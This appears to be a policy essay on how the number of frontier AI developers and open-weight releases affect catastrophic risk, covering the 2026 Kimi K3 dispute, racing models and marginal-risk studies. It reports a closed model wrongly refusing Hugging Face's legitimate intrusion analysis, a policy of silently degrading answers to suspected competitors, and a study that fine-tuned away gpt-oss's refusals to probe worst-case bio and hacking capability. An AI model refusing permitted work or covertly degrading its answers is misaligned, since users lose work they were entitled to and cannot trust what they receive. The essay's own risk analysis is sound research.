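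By 2025, Brooks worried more about companies' release habits than about licences. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-OSS two days before it released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed service, and Meta had suggested that it might keep its best future models closed. Brooks saw in this a shared policy of publishing only models that were already behind the frontier. He feared "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential tools from a handful of firms. He would permit publication by default and restrict it only where a model posed an unacceptable risk that no measure with fewer drawbacks could reduce. In support, he wrote that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is no longer true, at least in hacking.

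Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he objects to letting a few companies decide how to respond to those risks. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He wants a research commons with public and philanthropic funding and enough compute to work at the frontier, which would in effect be another frontier developer, accountable to different people.

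It is less clear how much power a few more developers would disperse. An eleventh American or Chinese company near the frontier wouldn't give most countries or most people any say. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest developers' budgets.

The other benefits are easier to observe, but some come from having several developers and others from published weights. Price competition requires only rival developers, whether or not they publish their weights. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, customisable and competitive with the leading American systems. The low prices may not last, however. The committees also found that the Chinese developers were making heavy losses with state support,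 and that new licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Having more than one supplier also helps when one fails. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion data. The model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking. Just Security reports that Hugging Face then did the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Another closed model with more accurate safeguards might have worked as well, but GLM-5.2's open weights also let the staff keep the data in-house. Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers overall is a harder question.

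Open weights don't always produce variety. Howard cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warned that a monoculture of a few models could worsen security risks. A flaw in one model would appear in every product built on it, and this applies to open models too. Alibaba's Qwen alone has a vast number of derivatives, and the House committees point out that a derivative can carry the original's behaviour into other products without disclosing where it came from. Separately trained models have fewer flaws in common than products built on the same model.

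Outside scrutiny is the benefit most closely tied to publishing a model's weights. With the weights, auditors can look for hidden faults before a hospital or bank relies on the model, and independent researchers can try out safeguards without asking permission. Konwinski describes safety as "error correction" and compares AI with aviation and medicine, which improved because people could openly challenge mistaken assumptions. Howard adds that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building frontier models partly on the ground that nobody can study the risks without access to the best systems. If that is true, other researchers need access too. They don't always need the weights. CAISI and AISI tested K3 before Moonshot published its weights, although the way Moonshot hosted the model limited those tests.

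### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became a political dispute within days of K3's launch on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI first offered the model as a service and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The company was franker than much of the press. It wrote in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and it acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience".

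Some US officials wanted to limit Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from using their models without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left the government, and K3 revived the effort. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, opposed it, writing that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

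The administration publicly attacked how Moonshot had made K3. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that a White House official said the company had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that officials defended open-weight models in general in the same week. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Nathan Lambert doubted the charge that it had copied Fable 5, because that model had been public for only about five weeks when K3 appeared.

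On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. They argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models, keep prices down and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked for more compute for researchers and for no "premature restrictions". Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, and Anthropic was not among them.

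Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his aim.

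Despite their quarrel, the two sides agreed on several points. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them and modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and accepted that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. Both sides thought the law should deal with illicit distillation directly, without sweeping limits on open models.

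Neither side objected to the number of developers. Amodei's main concern was that authoritarian governments might have more powerful models than the United States, which is an objection to particular actors. His second concern was about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that might have serious alignment problems, and about how hard such models are to control once anyone can download them. That is an objection to capabilities and releases, which the argument in premises allows.

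The signatories and Amodei disagreed about how to act under uncertainty. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and argued that openness makes AI safer by letting more people find and fix faults. Amodei thought openness was at least as likely to make AI less safe, and wanted testing before release to settle the question. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for most products, because the maker can recall one that proves dangerous. No one can recall published weights, so the signatories' standard is too weak for a capability that could do catastrophic damage the first time someone used it. The standard seems about right for the great majority of models, which have no such capability.

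Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Just Security's article treats Anthropic's campaign against distillation as an indirect way to remove its main open competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

The immediate outcome favoured the signatories. In August the White House adopted a framework that let developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release but did not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November the government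 and American developers put pressure on training by clamping down on the ways Chinese companies had obtained chips and model outputs, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

### Why the argument weakens as the frontier rises

If ten developers have frontier models and none of those models could help anyone cause a catastrophe, an eleventh developer at the same level adds little danger, even if it is careless. But if the same ten developers improve their models until each could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, a single theft, careless release or ill-intentioned owner could be enough for disaster, even though the number of developers has not changed.

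In that second world, an eleventh developer would still only match an existing level of capability, but that would no longer be reassuring. Safety would depend entirely on keeping the capability away from people who would use it and on defences against those who got it anyway. The argument therefore works well while frontier-equivalent models lack catastrophic capabilities, and it gets weaker as the frontier rises, whether or not the number of developers changes.

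Hacking changed in a similar but milder way in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws first. In July, K3 still could not take over a target in any of the 41 browser tasks. AISI had found that other open-weight models were closing the gap in hacking, but warned that this did not predict whether they would replicate Mythos Preview's jump. By September, one had come close. Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks by itself. Z.ai was already one of the developers near the frontier, so the change came from a better model and its release, with no increase in the number of developers.

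Attackers don't need the newest model either. The House committees cite public reports that an intruder used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks and other financial institutions that autumn. Amodei expects biology to be worse than hacking, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to deliver.

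If the danger depends on what frontier models can do, how fast the frontier moves matters more than how many companies are near it. Willison noted that 1,324 employees of frontier developers asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the letter in favour of open weights. The two positions are compatible, because someone can welcome many developers and open models at today's level and still want more time before any of them reaches the next one.

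## When the number or identity of developers raises the risk

The simplest argument against a growing number of developers is that once models are capable enough for a single mistake to cause a catastrophe, each additional developer raises the chance of such a mistake. The testing accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were mistakes of this kind on a smaller scale.

### Many small chances

Suppose each of N developers has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, through an error or a reckless release, and that their failures are independent. The year passes safely only if all N avoid catastrophe, which has a probability of (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

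P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 percent, P is 4.9 percent with five developers, 9.6 percent with ten and 39.5 percent with fifty. Going from ten developers to eleven raises P by about 0.9 points. The risk also builds up over time, so ten such developers would have a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years.

Nobody has measured p, so these percentages only illustrate the arithmetic. They also depend on treating all developers as equally careful, which they aren't. When the probabilities differ, the formula becomes

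P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If nine careful developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and one reckless developer has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 20.7 percent. Shutting down the nine careful developers would lower it only to 20 percent, while shutting down the reckless one would lower it to 0.9 percent.

It is also doubtful that developers' failures are independent, because developers read the same papers, hire from each other and use similar safeguards, so one flaw could affect them all. If their failures were perfectly correlated, P would stay at 1 percent for any number of developers. If about half of each developer's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, fifty developers would have a 22.6 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, down from 39.5 percent if their failures were independent. This is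 only partly reassuring, because the expected number of failures is the same and they would tend to come all at once. Correlation helps if a single catastrophe would be final, but not if the damage from each one adds up.

Followers may also face less risk than leaders. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties from the danger of using a model of a given capability. If most of the danger comes from being the first to train a model at a new level of capability, followers add little. With two leaders at 1 percent and 48 followers at 0.05 percent, P is 4.3 percent, about the same as for five equal developers. But each follower still has to secure and monitor its own model every year. A leader's clean record shows only that its own precautions were enough, and some followers have released models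 with much weaker safeguards.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even careful, well-meaning developers can add risk if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees. He mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

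The same could happen with the weights of a dangerous model. Suppose publishing them would do net harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale, and five developers with equivalent models estimate that value at −2.1, −1.6, −1.1, −0.5 and +0.3. Their average estimate is correct and four of them decline to publish, but the fifth publishes, so the harm occurs anyway.

In general, each of N developers sees the true value V* plus a random error and publishes if the result is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one publishes is

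P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

With V* at −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone developer publishes wrongly 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten. The risk rises because publication depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows, even though the average gets more accurate. This happens even if the developers are unselfish and have no general bias towards optimism.

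The unilateralist's curse can also prevent useful action when any one member of a group can block it. An agreement among developers to slow down may need all of them to join, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will wrongly judge the agreement harmful and refuse.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can start by sharing evidence and reasoning, but that may not end the disagreement, and sometimes the evidence is itself the dangerous information.

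Developers can also discount their own optimism. A sensible bidder at an auction knows that the winner has probably overestimated the prize, so they bid lower. Similarly, a developer should ask what publication is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. When the true values and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best policy for four developers is for each to publish only if its own estimate exceeds 1. In the example with a true value of −1, this would cut the chance of wrongful publication from 50 percent to 9 percent. A model with a true value of +1 would still be published about 94 percent of the time.

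Under the third remedy, people keep their opinions and change only what they do. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. In practice, the paper recommends deferring to laws, customs and institutions that prevent people from acting alone. It mentions scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous content after two published studies seemed to help bioweapons development.

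The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the result applies only to naive agents. A rational agent knows that its choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that their silence may be evidence against publishing. But if everyone reasoned this way and always stayed silent, silence would reveal nothing, so the stable outcome is for each agent to publish some of the time. In the post's example, fifteen agents each judge a paper's value correctly 75 percent of the time, and those who think it good should publish about 15 percent of the time. By the post's formula, they would publish a harmful paper 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for naive agents and less than 2 percent for a majority vote.

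In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials will catch most mistakes. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all of these groups. Publishing a model's weights removes one later safeguard, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model as it could a closed service.

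The formula could underestimate or overestimate the risk from AI developers. It leaves out the money or attention they earn from releases, which gives them more reason to publish. It also treats their judgements as independent, although they can influence each other. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, every other developer learned that a competitor considered such a model dangerous. N is also smaller than the number of developers, since it counts only those who have the dangerous capability and might publish it.

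### Racing

So far each developer's level of care has been fixed, but competition might lower it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

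A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Skimping on safety can gain a team at most one point, so skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a reckless team can easily beat a more skilful one when μ is small.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with a probability of 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

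se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, adding teams reduces safety, because a team that thinks it is unlikely to win has less to lose by being careless.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second. The table shows the probability of disaster calculated from the formulas at e = 1.

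| What each team knows | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 10 | 9.7% | 21.9% |

An extra team lowers the danger only when teams know just their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. At full enmity, a third team lowers the danger once μ exceeds about 5, and an eleventh team once it exceeds about 26. At those thresholds the danger is already low, about 5 percent with two teams and under one in 100,000 with ten. Real developers hide some internal models but publish benchmark scores, so they are probably closer to the case where everyone's capability is public. In that case, extra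 teams always increase the danger.

Later models disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two is generally the worst number, as long as the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. Players choose how loosely to restrict a technology. If anyone goes past some unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, looser players are more likely to win. The incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This fraction falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.09 for ten, because loosening restrictions slightly rarely changes who wins a crowded contest. But Polborn assumes that everyone faces the same limit, so extra players can't add independent accidents. The identity of the players also matters in the model, because all players end up equally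 loose, and the most reckless player's preferences determine how loose that is.

A year later, the same economist co-wrote a paper with nearly the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts a larger share of its fixed resources into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

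Gan quantifies a similar argument. The model assumes that three developers each spend half their compute on capability research and together face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With two developers the chance falls to 53 percent, and with four or five it rises to 81 percent. These figures illustrate the incentives and don't estimate the real risk. They also leave out the extra accidents that new developers might have, because the model keeps total danger the same when a developer joins and the common pace doesn't change. In a variant where each developer adds its own danger, developers can slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five.

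In this model, how the developers behave matters more than how many there are. Removing one of the three lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that slows all three to the best common pace lowers it from 75 percent to 6 percent. If only one slows to that pace, the others still race and the risk is 57 percent. The race would also end if every developer published its findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real publication is slower and less complete.

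Competing developers don't always race. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms adjust their speed as they observe each other. They race when the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either outcome can last. The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game. If the benefit of winning is W and the harm from a catastrophe is D, neither side gains by building alone once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. Each side still has to be confident that the other will hold back, which is harder to arrange among ten developers than between two.

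Transparency worsens racing in one model and reduces it in another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. This second model seems closer to an industry that releases a new AI model every few weeks.

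*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a laboratory game chose the unsafe option more often. New developers usually start behind, so they may be more tempted to neglect safety. However, evidence on such races is limited, and a laboratory game is weak evidence of how companies behave.

### When AI speeds up AI research

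In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. Such automation could make a small lead much more valuable. In Gan's model, better AI eventually makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. The first half of the progress to superhuman research ability takes 15 months and the second half takes only three, so a developer three months behind is only halfway there when the leader finishes. Three quarters of the danger in the model also falls in the second half, when there is the least time to notice a mistake.

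Secrecy would also matter more. If rivals learn about a new internal model only after two months, a developer that quietly speeds up gets a two-month head start, and faster research means more progress in that time.

The effect on distant followers could be the opposite. If leaders pull so far ahead that followers can't catch up by being reckless, followers have less reason to take risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this corresponds to a higher μ. So faster research probably intensifies the race among a few nearly level developers, and may weaken it for the rest. Faster research could also bring in new developers. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models find more efficient algorithms and so reduce the compute that others need to reach dangerous capabilities.

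### Who the developer is

Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government will have more powerful models than the United States, which doesn't depend on the number of developers. In his July statement for Anthropic, he writes that he fears such a government would use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers China's government the most capable threat, though not the only one. The most dangerous model, he writes, may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army, for drones, and to the security ministry, for surveillance. Nobody outside would download that model, so its developer's view of open weights makes no difference. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from such governments.

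The argument combines two dangers that need different levels of capability. Permanent military superiority would require a lead over the United States, and the best Chinese models publicly known are months behind. A government could repress its own citizens with a model well short of the frontier, because they have no rival model to defend themselves with. It wouldn't need to train that model, since it could run weights published by an American or Chinese company. Open release therefore matters for domestic repression, though not for the secret military model.

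One reply is that concentrated power is dangerous in anyone's hands. Konwinski grants that many leaders of frontier developers are thoughtful but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". Amodei partly agrees. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies in his January essay as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and train frontier models.

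A democratic government or a company could abuse a secret model too, though not all developers are necessarily equally likely to. Courts, elections, journalists and staff who can resign in public make abuse harder to carry out and to hide, but they work poorly against a programme nobody knows about. A developer's nationality is therefore a rough guide to this danger. A better guide is whether anyone outside the organisation can find out what it is doing and stop it. By that test, a second developer that answers to different people could make the world safer, especially if the alternative is one government or company with an unmatched model.

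Fear of a particular rival can also make a race worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. *Racing to the Precipice* models that attitude as high enmity. With two teams, no information and μ at 1, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. With five teams, the same change reduces it only from 80 percent to 60, so enmity and the number of teams reinforce each other.

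### What an eleventh developer would add

The number of developers directly affects the risk from independent accidents and the unilateralist's curse, and in most models of racing it affects the risk from racing too. But how much risk one more developer adds depends on who it is. Suppose an eleventh company becomes able to train models that can cause catastrophes. If it is careful, keeps its model closed and trails the leaders by six months, it adds a small chance of an accident and probably little pressure to race. If it is willing to publish the weights, it adds another chance that somebody will misjudge the danger. If it is level with the leader, the leader has more reason to hurry. If it secretly works for an unaccountable government, it would be dangerous even if it were the only developer.

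A cap on the number of developers would treat all of these companies alike. It could shut out a careful newcomer and leave a reckless incumbent in place, in which case nearly all of the risk in the earlier ten-developer example would remain.

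## What publishing a model's weights changes

Publishing a model's weights ends most of its developer's control over it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then offered the model more widely through its API, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations.

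### From private model to public download

First, publishing a model's weights lets more people use it. Z.ai, which could choose its security partners, can't choose who downloads a public file. Restrictions on downloads are also hard to enforce. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites LLaMA 1, which Meta intended for approved researchers in 2023 but which soon circulated freely.

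Tse and colleagues expect most misuse of frontier open-weight models to come from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of hardware and skill. But a skilled team can modify a model and publish the result, which people without that skill can then use.

The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies hosting open models for others know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with those companies. Such monitoring doesn't cover people who run the model privately. A developer can also build identifying marks into a model or its output, but these are harder to preserve once others can alter the weights.

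Publishing a model's weights also makes its safeguards much weaker. Filters that run on the developer's servers don't come with the weights, and users can remove the refusals trained into the model. Sometimes they do this by accident, because fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can erode safety training. Closed models have weak safeguards as well, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, but the developer of a closed model can still respond when it discovers a failure.

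Finally, nobody can recall the model. The developer and the download sites can stop distributing it, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are public. Before publishing, it also has to judge what people will be able to do with the weights years later, with better software tools and further training. Permanent access does help scientists repeat earlier experiments, which they can't do when those experiments relied on closed models that have since been retired, as developers regularly do with old models. Being unable to recall a model also matters little if the model can't help anyone do serious damage.

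### Marginal risk

Because so much harm is possible without any particular model, researchers try to isolate what a release adds. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Expected harm weights each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. Expected deaths rise from 10 a year to 12, so the release's marginal risk is two expected deaths a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

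Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

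They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, the six didn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. Researchers had often examined different steps, which helped explain why they disagreed so much.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They found considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had already made these much easier to produce, users could easily get around the models' safeguards, and good defences were hard to find. The marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case where open models had been successfully used this way for malicious ends.

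The second result is now out of date. It assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and the models of 2026 have cast serious doubt on that assumption. The framework is still useful, partly because its sixth step made the assumption easy to find. But it doesn't settle whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it has no way to weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

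### How the baseline can decide the answer

The baseline is the situation without the release, and researchers define it in different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expected harm from one kind of attack is 10 units a year if attackers have only the internet. Closed models raise it to 13, existing open-weight models to 19, and a new open-weight model to 20.

| Baseline | Harm at baseline | Harm after the new release | Difference |
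|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| The internet and closed models | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| Everything already available | 19 | 20 | 1 |

Only the last row gives the marginal risk of this release, an increase of about 5 percent, because the other models exist whether or not the developer publishes. The first row measures what all AI models have added together, and the second what all open-weight models have added. A critic who used the first row to say that this model doubles the risk would be counting the other models' effects too. The larger figures matter to a government, whose rules can affect every developer's releases.

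Even the last row requires care, because an attacker may not use everything available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that a developer can weaken its safeguards without adding much risk once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, the claim holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. The first two conditions are questionable, and the third is unlikely to hold because two models can have complementary strengths.

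Developers nevertheless rely on such comparisons. In October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models, some only implicitly. Williams and colleagues compared this to aviation, where they found it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more people.

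### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to measure the marginal risk of an open-weight model in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to create the most dangerous version of the model that a capable attacker could make. Developers had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, but that is a poor measure of risk when others can retrain the model. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train an equivalent model from scratch.

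The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model until it almost never refused, without damaging its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model.

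The altered model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but often by a small margin. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss at hacking. Every version scored below o3 on professional-level hacking competition puzzles. No model completed a multi-step attack on a simulated network without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

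These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The most dangerous version the researchers found was below an absolute level of concern, and in biology it added little to what people could already download. The researchers did not compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models in hacking.

The comparisons were biased in both directions. The researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But in biology they used a version of o3 without its usual refusals, to set an upper bound on what an attacker could extract from it. Ordinary customers could get less from o3, so gpt-oss may have added more to what they could do than the comparison implies.

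The researchers may also have underestimated the worst case. They had limited training data, used fairly simple software tools, and didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also couldn't test tools that didn't exist yet. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack, and none measured whether a person with the model would succeed in an attack, which requires trials with human participants.

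Passing such tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than failing them is of danger. Current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but the computer scientist David Krueger, quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), says they "cannot show that it is safe." Even so, OpenAI's study was much more informative than no study. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The article also criticises OpenAI for measuring against "a moving target" under its own internal rules, without external oversight.

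Open-weight models have since improved a great deal. Within six months, in January 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was already slightly above o3, the closed model OpenAI had used as its upper comparison, on Epoch AI's general index. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed that summer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites AISI's July estimate that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss doesn't establish that any of these later models is safe to publish.

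### Ten small steps

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. The arithmetic is simple. Let R₀ be the risk before the first release and R_k the risk after release number k. The marginal risk of each release is then

m_k = R_k − R_(k−1)

and over ten releases these add up to the whole increase:

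m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀ = R₁₀ − R₀

A limit on how much risk each release can add does not limit the total. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent, and a rule allows any release that adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Ten releases that each add 0.09 points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance to 1 percent, ten times the starting level. A rule based on percentage increases has the same problem. If it allows each release to be 25 percent riskier than the last, ten such increases can raise the risk to more than nine times the original.

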